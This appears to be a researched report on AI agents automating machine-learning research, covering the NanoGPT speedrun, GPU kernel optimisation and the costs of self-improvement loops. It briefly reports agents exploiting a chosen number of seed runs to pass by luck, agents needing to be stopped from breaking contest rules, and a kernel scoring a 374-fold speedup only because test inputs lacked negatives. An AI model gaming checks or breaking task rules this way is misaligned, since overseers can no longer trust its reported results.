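The matrices $U$ and $V$ describe a set of directions, and the singular values in $\Sigma$ give the strength of the change in each. Usually a few directions dominate. Muon replaces $G$ with approximately $UV^{\top}$, which gives every direction the same strength.

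Computing this exactly would be slow, so Muon uses a shortcut called Newton–Schulz iteration. It first shrinks the matrix so that no singular value exceeds 1. The version in the baseline script then repeats the following step 12 times:

$$X \leftarrow 2X - 1.5\,(XX^{\top})X + 0.5\,(XX^{\top})^2X.$$

This turns each singular value $\sigma$ into $2\sigma - 1.5\sigma^3 + 0.5\sigma^5$. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.83 after one step and 0.999 after two, while a value of 1 does not change.

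Two variants also rescale the matrix, NorMuon after the Newton–Schulz steps and MuonEq before them. The agents didn't invent either one. Claude, for example, learned of MuonEq from the contest's public page, where contestants post proposed code. Codex first tested MuonEq about 74 hours after testing NorMuon, although the two ideas are nearly the same.

Claude found a third variant, Contra-Muon, partly by luck. It had stopped working, and when people restarted it, it downloaded the latest public submissions, which included Contra-Muon. Claude's 2,930-step recipe relies on that method. Neither agent reliably checked for new submissions during a session.

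Prime Intellect also tried to make the agents more original. In one session, every idea had to pass a novelty check before the agent could test it, and neither agent improved on the baseline. In the next session, the agents could again use everything they and the other contestants had found, and progress resumed. The company concludes that agents are very good at tuning settings and combining methods but struggle to find new ideas and need new human records to keep improving.

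People intervened about 100 times, so the agents were not fully autonomous either. Most interventions were to check what an agent was doing, but some were to restart it, stop it from breaking the rules or get it off a single method. In the first session Claude was idle for about 22 hours because it repeatedly decided it had run out of options and waited for instructions. Codex almost never stopped, but it could spend hours on the same few settings. It also ended some runs before the learning rate had finished decaying, so it didn't see the loss those recipes would have reached.

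Both agents kept adding components and seldom tried removing any. When Prime Intellect had Claude prune its final recipe and retune some of what was left, the recipe needed about 20 fewer steps, a third of its 60-step lead over the human baseline.

### Eighteen models without internet access

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, covers 153 runs with 18 models on the same track. Each run used eight H200 GPUs, and some lasted more than a week. The agents had no internet access, which removed the most obvious source of borrowed ideas. They had the baseline script and the information that a better method existed.

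To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times, with random seeds that it could not change. A fixed script accepted the claim only if the average loss was below 3.27859. The target is 3.28, and the small margin is there to guard against luck. According to Prime Intellect, a recipe would pass by chance only about once in a thousand tries. This implies that the losses of single runs have a standard deviation $s$ of about 0.0013, since

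$$3.28 - 3.1 \times \frac{0.0013}{\sqrt{8}} \approx 3.2786.$$

The number of runs is fixed because some earlier agents exploited being able to choose it. An agent that can stop whenever its average looks good has many chances to pass by luck.

Under this rule the baseline takes 3,290 steps, although the contest had accepted it at 3,250. The best human result was 2,600. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps, so it closed

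$$\frac{3290 - 2726}{3290 - 2600} = \frac{564}{690} \approx 81.7\%$$

of the gap. The 2,600 figure was a claim in an open submission, and Prime Intellect did not put it through the same check. If that recipe also needed 40 extra steps, Fable 5 would have closed 87 percent of the gap. Nor is the record necessarily all human work, because Claude had published a record in May and later contestants could build on it.

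Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the leaderboard for these runs, shows how much the models differed. These are some of its entries:

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result (steps) | Share of gap closed | Agent time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
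| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

Fable 5's lead partly reflects its longer run. After 24 hours it was only 35 steps ahead of Opus 5, less than the 54 steps that typically separated two runs of the same model in the same harness. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued the most promising one, so the reported runs are better than typical. The broad ranking is more reliable, because Fable 5 and Opus 5 also lead when every model gets the same time, number of experiments or number of output tokens.

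Almost every model found the same successful techniques, so the stronger models didn't win by having better ideas. The weaker models often discarded techniques that worked. They dropped a whole family of methods after one bad run, or took a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was wrong. Grok 4.5 twice dropped a useful form of normalisation because of its own scaling bugs.

Stronger models first ran a borderline recipe on three seeds, and ran all eight only when it had a good chance of passing. Many of them also measured the noise themselves instead of relying on the estimate in the instructions, which was slightly too high. The 62 of 100 runs that did so are concentrated at the top of the table. In 42 runs the agent also discovered that training the same recipe twice with the same seed gives slightly different losses, because GPUs are not perfectly consistent. This variation is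 much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent can detect a smaller improvement by comparing two recipes on the same seed.

The best agents also went back to ideas that had failed. A setting that does nothing in one recipe may help in another, and Opus 5 set a new record by retuning one that it had already tried. Kimi K3 deleted two components that had produced its previous record, because a new form of normalisation made them useless. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began to test whether changes that were harmful alone could help in pairs. One pair that it tested late saved 31 steps.

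Agents sometimes worked out an idea on a small problem before using GPU time on it. Kimi K3 found that the Newton–Schulz coefficients in its recipe left the singular values between 0.68 and 1.13. It wrote a short program to search for better coefficients and found some that brought every value to between 0.999 and 1.001. But in real training the loss was 3.2890 with the new coefficients and 3.2868 with the old ones. A difference of 0.002 between two single runs could be chance, but the expected gain did not appear, and Kimi K3 revised its hypothesis.

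None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The winning techniques all resemble ones in published research. Prime Intellect can't tell whether this is a limit of the models or an effect of the contest, which rewards many small gains and gives an agent little reason to spend days on an idea that might fail.

Even an agent that works offline may depend on human work, because its model may have been trained on the relevant papers and code, or even on the contest itself. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes a method that deliberately trains an agent on the contest's time track by reinforcement learning, and gives it a collection of past record submissions to start from. OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train their models on the speedrun.

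### Why NanoGPT-Bench found much less progress

Results on NanoGPT-Bench were far less impressive. Intology, the company behind Locus, gave agents about 2.7 days on eight H100 GPUs, without internet access. Prime Intellect reports that the agents recovered less than 10 percent of the progress humans had made in five months.

The choice of model alone can make a difference of this size. In the August study, the 18 models tested under one set of rules closed between 7 and 82 percent of the gap, and ten of them closed less than a quarter. Testing only models from the lower half of that list would make it seem that agents can barely do this work.

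The compute budget also matters. Fable 5 closed 41 percent of the gap in one day and needed almost eight more days to double that. Its full run used about 1,670 GPU-hours, while an agent on NanoGPT-Bench gets about 520 on a slightly slower chip. But budget is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Fable 5 and Opus 5 both closed more than a third of the gap with only 192 GPU-hours.

Internet access can't explain the difference between NanoGPT-Bench and the August study, because neither allowed it, but it probably explains a good part of the May results. GPT-5.5 worked in the same coding assistant, Codex, in both of Prime Intellect's studies. In May, with access to other contestants' code, it got the step count down to 2,950. In August, without that access, it got down to only 3,234. The May agent also had far more compute, Claude's earlier results and occasional human help, so the comparison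 doesn't isolate the effect of internet access. Still, Codex's final recipe in May consisted largely of methods that others had published, including Contra-Muon.

The percentages also have different denominators. Prime Intellect divides by the gap between a tuned baseline and the latest record, while Intology divides by the gains people made in a particular five months. If most of those gains were hard to find, an agent could do useful work and still recover only a small share of them.

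### Tests beyond the speedrun

The speedrun has no agreed measure of how much human work each gain took. In 2024 Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR introduced RE-Bench, a benchmark that compares agents with people on seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning engineering. 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at the tasks. They scored above zero in 82 percent of attempts, and matched or beat METR's strong solutions in 24 percent. Agents at the time did better than people on small time budgets but fell behind on large ones, because they stopped finding improvements sooner.

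Eight hours now seems short, because Prime Intellect's best agent was still finding improvements after a week. Nobody has published a comparison with experts who worked on the same task for as long.

PostTrainBench covers a different stage of training. A base model has only learned to predict text, and post-training teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems reliably. The agent gets a small base model, one H100 and ten hours, and must raise the model's score on one of six tests. It has to decide what data to use and how to train on it, whereas the speedrun fixes both the data and the target. The result is also harder to interpret, because a higher score could mean that the model is more capable or that it has only learned the format of the test.

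An agent can also help a person who directs the work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, a speedup of about 1.8 times. The study was a pilot on one task, and it compared a newer model with an older one, so it doesn't show how much AI helps compared with working without it.

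All these tasks have a number to optimise, but much research work doesn't. METR addressed this in its November 2026 capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. METR is known for its "time horizon", which measures a model's ability by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete. In METR's earlier data, the time horizon doubled every four months. The update adds much longer tasks and some that depend more on judgement.

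AI models kept improving at tasks that a program can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. They did less well at tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models heavily on coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but can't easily train them the same way to choose a research question.

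The trend in these horizons is more certain than their exact length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If METR's human testers were consistently faster or slower than typical people, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 20 hours could be anywhere from about 9 to 46 hours.

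### From a small model to a large one

Some discoveries on small models do carry over to larger ones. Muon began in the speedrun and was later used to train models thousands of times larger, and the changes from Karpathy's two-day run also helped a model with twice as many layers. But these are the cases that people noticed, so they don't show how often speedrun tricks transfer. Measuring that would require testing a representative sample of tricks on a large model, including ones that look unpromising, and each test would take far more compute than a speedrun.

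A training trick may save less as models grow. Suppose one saves 10 percent of the training steps at 124 million weights, and the saving falls by a third with every tenfold increase in size. At 124 billion weights, it would save only 3 percent. Another trick might require 1 percent more steps on the small model but save 10 percent on the large one. A loop that tests only the small model would keep the first trick and discard the second, so it can overrate minor changes and miss the most valuable ones.

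Unlike the speedrun's model, many large models use a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only some of the weights. The speedrun's training also takes minutes on one machine, so it doesn't involve keeping thousands of GPUs working together for weeks. Prime Intellect itself isn't strongly convinced that methods from this kind of speedrun would scale or be used in real training.

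Even a recipe that transfers perfectly improves only one part of a developer's work. Suppose pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, uses 40 percent of a company's compute. Cutting the number of pretraining steps by 17 percent, as Fable 5 did relative to the baseline, would free about 7 percent of the company's compute if each step took no longer than before. A company with a well-tuned recipe would probably save less, because it may already use many of the published methods that the agents rediscovered.

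## Agents that speed up the software their chips run

Besides reducing the number of training steps with a better recipe, developers can shorten each step with faster software. Much of each step is spent running kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two matrices. Researchers rarely write their own kernels and usually use PyTorch, a machine-learning library that runs a ready-made kernel for each operation.

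A custom kernel can run faster than ready-made ones by combining several operations, which engineers call fusion. Suppose a script doubles every number in a large array, adds 1, and replaces negative results with zero. Three separate kernels would each read the whole array from the chip's main memory and write it back, for six passes over the data. A fused kernel reads each number once, does all three steps and writes the result, for two passes in total. Moving the data takes nearly all the time here, so the fused version is about three times as fast.

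Kernels suit self-improvement loops because a machine can check both their correctness and their speed. It compares a kernel's output with that of the plain PyTorch code, which gives the right answer for any input, and times the run. A run often takes only milliseconds, compared with five minutes for each candidate in Karpathy's loop.

### One kernel cycle

The agent writes a kernel, and a compiler translates it into instructions for the chip. If the kernel doesn't compile, the agent gets the error message and tries again. The harness then runs the kernel and the PyTorch code on the same random inputs and compares the outputs. They rarely match to the last digit, because adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding, so the harness accepts differences below some tolerance, such as 0.001. If the kernel passes, the harness times it over many runs, and a profiler shows where the time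 went. It might show that the chip's arithmetic units sat idle 80 percent of the time, waiting for data. The agent might then fuse two operations, or keep some data in the small, fast memory next to those units, and submit the new kernel for the same tests.

*AutoKernel* (2026) describes a loop like this. The harness tests each edit for correctness in five stages, then keeps the edit, reverts it or moves on to another kernel. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory built a similar loop around AlphaEvolve. Models in the cloud write the kernels, and the Frontier supercomputer compiles, runs and checks them on its GPUs.

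The agent in *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) kept its slow original kernel as a fallback for cases the fast one didn't cover yet, so the program stayed correct. Several of its decisive gains came from changes outside the kernels, such as removing a data copy that took about 38 microseconds per call.

### Faster than what?

The usual test of this skill is *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which has 250 PyTorch programs: 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations and 50 complete models. The score, $\text{fast}_p$, is the share of tasks on which a kernel is correct and more than $p$ times as fast as PyTorch. According to *AutoSci* (2026), the best models of early 2025 matched PyTorch on fewer than 20 percent of the tasks in one attempt. Ten rounds of feedback raised DeepSeek-R1's share on the chains of operations from 36 to 72 percent. According to *AutoKernel*, a system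 called CUDA Agent produced faster code than PyTorch's own compiler a year later on every task in the first two groups and on 92 percent of the complete models.

But a speedup depends on the baseline. Recent Nvidia GPUs have special units for multiplying matrices, and PyTorch uses them for ordinary 32-bit numbers only if the user adds a line of code. The standard KernelBench timings leave them off, so a kernel can look fast just by using them. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) switched them on for PyTorch and also tested each kernel on inputs of different sizes and signs. Seven models each got five attempts per problem, without feedback, and each model's fastest correct kernel counted. The average speedup of the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43 to 0.88, which is slower than PyTorch. One of its kernels had shown a 374-fold speedup under the old rules. The task was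 to replace negative numbers with zero, but the test inputs contained no negative numbers, so the kernel returned its input unchanged.

Even when the average is below 1, a developer can benefit by using the kernels that are faster and keeping PyTorch's for everything else. GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 52 percent of the single operations, 65 percent of the chains and 32 percent of the complete models. However, Zhang and colleagues found that 28 percent of its correct kernels needed more memory than PyTorch's, which could rule them out for a large model.

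### AlphaEvolve at Google

Google gave AlphaEvolve a harder baseline to beat, software that Google's engineers had already tuned. One target was a kernel that multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini, Google's family of language models. The matrices don't fit in the chip's fast memory, so the kernel splits them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on details of the chip, and engineers had written rules for choosing it. AlphaEvolve, which evolves a population of programs, searched for better rules. A bad rule could slow the kernel but couldn't make its answers wrong, because tiling only changes how the kernel divides the work. Google used half the real matrix shapes it had collected for the search and the other half for testing.

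Novikov and colleagues report that the new rules made the kernel 23 percent faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. The search took days, compared with weeks of expert work.

AlphaEvolve also improved how Google assigns jobs to the machines in its data centres. A machine can run out of processor capacity while much of its memory is still free, and no other job can then use that memory. AlphaEvolve found a short formula that scores each machine for a given job:

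$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right),$$

where $c$ is the fraction of the machine's free processor capacity that the job needs, and $m$ is the same for memory. If a job needs half of both on one machine, the score is −3. On another machine where it needs 80 percent of the free processor capacity but only 20 percent of the free memory, the score is −5.25, so the job goes to the first. The two ratios penalise lopsided use. The formula recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. It deals with processors and memory, though, so this doesn't mean that Google gained 0.7 percent more accelerators.

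AlphaEvolve produced two other results in 2025 that were closer to the hardware. It achieved a speedup of up to 32.5 percent in a kernel for attention, the operation that lets a language model relate each token to the others. It also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a TPU, Google's own AI chip, although Google's other design tools independently caught the same inefficiency.

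In May 2026 Novikov and colleagues reported that Google now regularly uses AlphaEvolve to design its next generation of TPUs, and that one circuit it proposed will be part of the chip. In two days AlphaEvolve found better rules for what to keep in a cache, a job that had taken people months. It also cut the amount of extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20 percent. The update contains no new figure for Gemini's training time.

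### Why a 23 percent gain became 1 percent

Amdahl's law explains the gap between the speedup of a kernel and the speedup of the whole program. Suppose a program takes one hour and a fraction $p$ of that goes into the code we want to improve. If we make that code $s$ times as fast, its part shrinks to $p/s$ and the rest stays at $1-p$, so the overall speedup is

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

If some code uses 20 percent of a program's running time, doubling that code's speed makes the whole program $1/(0.8 + 0.1) \approx 1.11$ times as fast. Doubling it again makes the program only another 6 percent faster, because that code now takes up just 11 percent of the running time. Even if that code took no time at all, the program would be only 1.25 times as fast as it was originally.

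For AlphaEvolve's kernel, $s = 1.23$ and the total time fell by 1 percent, so

$$p\left(1 - \frac{1}{1.23}\right) = 0.01, \qquad p \approx 0.053.$$

The figures fit together if the kernel took up about 5 percent of Gemini's training time. That is plausible for one kernel among many, but Google hasn't published the actual share, so the estimate can't be confirmed. If it is right, even an infinitely fast kernel would have cut training time by only about 5 percent. The same effect shows up in the NanoGPT speedrun, where the two agent-credited records that METR attributes to kernel changes each made training less than 2 percent faster.

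These gains feed back into AI research because faster software frees compute. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it sped up the training of models that its later versions would use. But the feedback from one such gain is small. If all of a company's jobs take 1 percent less time, the same chips can run about 1 percent more experiments. Even on the generous assumption that 1 percent more experiments make the next saving 1 percent larger, that saving is 1.01 percent instead of 1 percent. In 2025, these improvements also took months to reach the next version of AlphaEvolve. Kernel savings would have to be much larger, or combine with many other gains, to speed up research noticeably.

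### Training a model on a single kernel

AlphaEvolve's models don't change during a search. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes TTT-Discover, a method that keeps training the model while it works on one problem. In each of 50 steps, the open model gpt-oss-120b writes 512 solutions. For a kernel problem, the harness times them, and a training update makes the model more likely to write kernels like the fastest ones. A run costs about $500.

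Reinforcement learning normally maximises the average reward, but here only the best kernel matters. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

$$\log E\left[e^{\beta R}\right],$$

where $R$ is the reward, which is higher for faster kernels, and a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to the best attempts. Suppose one version of the model always earns a reward of 1, and another earns 0.5 nine times out of ten and 2 the tenth time. The second has a lower average, 0.65. But with $\beta = 3$ the formula gives 3.0 for the first and 3.8 for the second, so training favours the version that occasionally does something exceptional. The method also chooses which earlier kernel to start from by the best result that kernel has led to, not by the mean as UCB1 does.

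The main kernel test was TriMul, an operation from DeepMind's protein-structure system AlphaFold. People had already competed on this test. The table gives running times in microseconds.

| GPU | Best human | Best of 25,600 attempts without training | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,532 | 9,220 | 2,198 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Nvidia B200 | 1,039 | 3,255 | 914 |
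| AMD MI300X | 2,516 | 4,902 | 1,556 |

The winning kernel was about twice as fast as the best human one on the A100 and 14 percent faster on the B200, although the search timed its candidates only on H100s. The same number of attempts without training produced far slower kernels. Each of those attempts also started from scratch, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from training and how much from building on earlier kernels.

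The competition's organisers reviewed the result and found the approach similar to the best human solutions but better executed, with more operations fused. They warned that it stores intermediate results as 16-bit numbers, which the rules allow but which could cause numerical problems in a full program. On a second problem, an attention kernel used in models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, TTT-Discover came within about 1 percent of the best human time but didn't significantly beat it.

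Other systems soon improved on the TriMul time. *K-Search* (2026) reports 1,030 microseconds on an H100. These records are real, but METR cautions that their size relative to human effort is hard to judge and that people mostly report successes.

### The strongest results of 2026

Entrants in a 2026 contest tried to write faster kernels than those in FlashInfer, a library for running language models. The agents in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* wrote a kernel for mixture-of-experts models that was 1.71 times as fast as the library's, slightly above the winning speedup of 1.68 in the track for agents with human help. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports speedups of 1.12 to 29.68 times on five tasks from the same contest. Its fully autonomous agents produced slower kernels than agents with human help did.

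The numbers in AI companies' own tests are much larger. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sped up the code in its hard kernel task by a factor of 431, compared with 399 for Mythos Preview and 372 for Opus 4.7. Anthropic equates a factor of 200 with eight hours of human work and 300 with forty hours. All three models exceed 300, so Anthropic can no longer use the task to show that a model falls short of a skilled engineer. Its September *System Card* (2026) for the next models no longer has a section for the set of tasks that included this one.

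A speedup of 431 times is possible only when the starting code is very slow. The code written by the agent in *Ask, Don't Equip* ran 1.16 times as fast as FlashAttention-3, an attention kernel that experts had tuned for the H100's generation of chips. It was at least as fast as the expert kernel in 135 of 182 cases, and was faster mostly on irregular workloads, such as batches of texts with different lengths. On regular workloads it only matched the expert kernel's speed, and in one low-precision case it ran at 0.67 times that speed.

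### The ceiling set by the chip

Any chip has a peak arithmetic rate $P$, in operations per second, and a memory bandwidth $B$, in bytes per second. If a kernel does $I$ operations for each byte it moves to or from main memory, its speed cannot exceed

$$\min(P,\ I \times B).$$

Engineers call this limit the roofline. An H100 can do roughly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second and move about 3.35 trillion bytes per second to or from memory. A kernel therefore needs about 300 operations per byte to keep the arithmetic units busy. Adding two arrays of 16-bit numbers takes one operation for every six bytes, so even perfect code runs at less than a thousandth of the chip's peak. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 1,400 operations per byte, so the arithmetic rate limits its speed.

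Fusion helps with memory limits because it does the same operations while moving fewer bytes. A plain attention kernel stores a score for every pair of tokens, and *AVO* (2026) explains that moving this large table makes the kernel memory-bound on long texts. FlashAttention processes the table in tiles and never stores all of it, which shifts the limit from bandwidth to arithmetic. *Xe-Forge* (2026) plots kernels for Intel GPUs against the roofline and shows one above the ceiling after fusion and a change of algorithm. No kernel can exceed its chip's physical limits, so the plotted ceiling presumably reflects the work that the original version did.

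The closer code gets to the hardware's peak speed, the less an agent can improve it. *AutoKernel* reports that FlashAttention-2 reached 50 to 73 percent of the A100's theoretical peak and that FlashAttention-3 reached 85 percent on the H100. A kernel at 50 percent of peak could at most double its speed, while one at 85 percent could become at most 1.18 times as fast. If attention takes up 20 percent of a program's running time, by Amdahl's law that 1.18-fold gain would speed up the whole program by only 3 percent. This fits the results of *Ask, Don't Equip*, whose agent found little to improve on the regular workloads that experts had tuned most heavily.

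Suppose a kernel runs at 50 percent of the chip's peak speed, and each round of work closes half the remaining gap. The kernel reaches 75 percent after one round, 87.5 percent after two and about 94 percent after three. These rounds speed it up by factors of 1.5, 1.17 and 1.07. The total speedup can't exceed 2, because the kernel can't run faster than the chip's peak.

Lower numerical precision or an algorithm that needs fewer operations can raise the ceiling, but both go beyond tuning the existing code. A new chip also raises it, often unevenly. *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) notes that Nvidia's Blackwell chips doubled the throughput of the matrix units but not the bandwidth of the fast on-chip memory that feeds them. Engineers had balanced older kernels for a different ratio, so those kernels need reworking, which gives agents new speedups to find.

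## What a cycle costs and how far a fixed budget goes

Each cycle of a self-improvement loop costs money in up to three places. The agent uses tokens to read the code and write a candidate, the candidate has to run, and the loop may run it several times to reduce noise. If the tokens cost $a$ and one run costs $e$, a cycle with $r$ runs costs

$$a + re.$$

If the tokens for each cycle cost $0.50 and each run costs $5, a budget of $1,000 pays for 181 cycles with one run each, but only 24 with eight runs each. Making the tokens free would only raise the number of one-run cycles from 181 to 200.

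When agents rewrite their own harnesses, the runs usually cost far more than the tokens. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, give prices for SIFT, their system for improving coding agents:

| Step | Cost | Processor time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a new version of the agent | $0.12 | 0.19 |
| One comparison of two versions by a model judge | $0.044 | 0.004 |
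| Testing a version on 50 Polyglot tasks | $6.00 | 2.6 |

Without the judge, testing would make up 98 percent of the cost of a candidate. Fu and colleagues note that earlier searches of this kind could cost more than $22,000 on SWE-bench.

When METR ran agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, experiments also made up about 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its harness was wasteful because each agent had 32 GPUs available the whole time.

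When tests use little compute, the agent becomes the largest expense. This was the case in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), where an agent improved a program that uses a language model to write strategies for simulated games. The agent used 50,000 to 100,000 tokens per round, while each test took 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and less than a minute of simulation. A cheaper agent would noticeably reduce the total cost there but save almost nothing in SIFT, where a better agent could easily make up for its higher price by wasting fewer tests.

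### Judging candidates before testing them

In SIFT, a language model compares candidate agents before anyone pays to test them. It reads the full source code of two agents and picks the one that looks better, without seeing the benchmark tasks or any results. It compares each new agent with at most ten strong ones from the archive, so a full round of judging costs about $0.44.

To turn these wins and losses into a ranking, SIFT uses the Bradley–Terry model, a method for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each agent $i$ a strength $\theta_i$, chosen so that the probability of the judge preferring $i$ to $j$ is

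$$\frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i + \theta_j}.$$

If A beats B in three of four comparisons, and B beats C in three of four, strengths of 9 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C fit the results. The model then predicts that A would beat C 90 percent of the time, although the judge never compared them.

SIFT picks the next agent to modify with a probability proportional to

$$\frac{e^{-\alpha r_b - \beta r_a}}{(1+v)^{\eta}},$$

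where $r_b$ is the agent's rank according to the judge, $r_a$ is its rank by test accuracy, and $v$ is how often the loop has already picked it. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\eta$ set the weight of each part. An untested agent borrows its parent's accuracy, so the loop can build on it while its test is still waiting. The same two ranks decide which agents get tested first. Most of the time saved comes from writing and testing new agents in parallel, and the judge's rankings add a further saving.

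On the full Polyglot benchmark, SIFT raised the score of an agent using a small Qwen model from 20.0 to 31.1 percent, for $34 and 224 hours of processor time. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by the success of their descendants, reached 30.5 percent in 347 hours. The scores differ by only about one task, so the saving in processor time is the more meaningful result. With an agent using OpenAI's o3-mini, SIFT reached 35.1 percent with GPT-5.4 as the judge, 31.6 percent with the weaker GPT-5-mini, and 29.8 percent with no judge. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the knowledge of a judge stronger than the agent it judges.

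A judge can also correct for luck. Fu and colleagues ran one search with the judge and one without it on TerminalBench, using 50 of its 89 tasks to guide the search. The highest-scoring agent from each search solved 19 of the 50, up from 14 for the starting agent. These apparent gains were noise, because when the researchers ran the two agents three more times on all 89 tasks, they solved an average of 25 and 26, while the starting agent averaged 26. The agent that the judge ranked highest had solved only 18 of the 50 tasks during the search, but it averaged 32.7 of the 89. The judge had detected from the top scorer's code that the agent's main new feature, a step that checks its answers, was switched off by default.

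This comparison is based on one search of each kind. A weaker judge, GPT-5, ranked all the agents about as well as the stronger one, but it ordered the top five no better than chance. Weaker judges seem better at discarding poor candidates than at choosing among good ones.

### Removing task tests from the loop

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, went further and removed task tests from the loop. In each round of their method, ELITE, the agent finds seven weaknesses in its own code and writes a separate fix for each, always starting from the same version. Scripts check that every fixed version compiles, loads and keeps the functions that the harness needs. The model then reads the versions that pass, decides which fixes work well together, and combines them in one new version. This version replaces the old one if it passes stricter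 checks, including a short trial of its main functions.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the two Gödel machines, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and three runs of each method:

| | Starting agent | ELITE | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (%) | 60.0 | 85.6 | 86.7 | 88.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (%) | 64.0 | 73.3 | 63.3 | 65.3 |
| Polyglot (%) | 64.0 | 69.3 | 62.7 | 64.7 |
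| Task tests during the search | | 0 | 810 | 800 |
| Hours | | 4.9 | 43.2 | 15.7 |
| Tokens (millions) | | 80 | 2,900 | 2,100 |
| Cost | | $8 | $45 | $30 |

The Darwin Gödel Machine took 8.8 times as long as ELITE, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine took 3.2 times as long. ELITE scored slightly lower on SWE-bench Pro, but the researchers used only 60 of the benchmark's tasks, so the gaps amount to one or two tasks. The two Gödel machines also used those 60 tasks to guide their searches, which probably inflated their scores. On the two benchmarks not used in any search, ELITE clearly improved the starting agent's scores, while the other methods barely changed them.

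The drawback of this saving is that the loop never measures whether a change helped. Ren and colleagues tested the versions from one run after the run finished. In the first successful round, six of the seven separate fixes scored between 77 and 83 percent, but the seventh scored 3 percent even though it had passed every check. The combined version scored 82 percent. Over ten rounds the loop accepted five new versions, and two of them were worse than the version they replaced.

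Tests still helped on the benchmark that supplied them. One variant tested all seven versions on 30 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, kept the best one, and reached a final score of 91.7 percent on that benchmark. It did worse than ELITE on the other two benchmarks, and Ren and colleagues ran it only once. They also tried removing the scripts that check for broken code, and the average score over the three benchmarks fell to 52.0 percent, below the starting agent's 62.7. The loop can therefore work without task tests, but it needs these checks, which take much less compute.

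### Predicting which experiment to run

A model can often detect a broken tool by reading a harness's code, but predicting the loss from a training script is much harder. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, therefore use the model's judgement to choose which experiments to run rather than to replace experiments. Their agent writes 15 candidate scripts at a time. A language model compares them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and only the winner runs. The researchers use comparisons because they found that language models were unreliable at predicting actual scores.

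The tests covered 20 machine-learning tasks, with ten runs per task and 24 hours on one H200 GPU for each run. On a scale where 1 is the best published result, choosing a candidate at random scored 0.684, choosing by tournament scored 0.711, and letting the model run small pilot experiments before choosing scored 0.729. The pilots slowed progress at first because they used the same GPU, but they led to better results by the end. An idealised version that ran all 15 candidates but counted the GPU time of only one scored 0.748, so better choices at this step could add little more.

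With either method, the agent took about 15 hours to match the result that random choice reached in 24. Both methods save experiment compute but use more agent compute, because the agent writes and compares 15 scripts instead of writing one.

### What a larger budget buys

Spending more on the same loop doesn't reliably give a better result. In *AGL-SKILL*, Tsui, Zhang and Yang (2026) gave coding agents $5, $10 or $25 to improve another agent on one of five benchmarks. The improved agents beat those from earlier published methods on every benchmark. But the $25 runs beat the $5 runs in only two thirds of the comparisons, by an average of 3 percentage points. In a quarter of the $25 runs, the coding agent stopped with more than $5 left.

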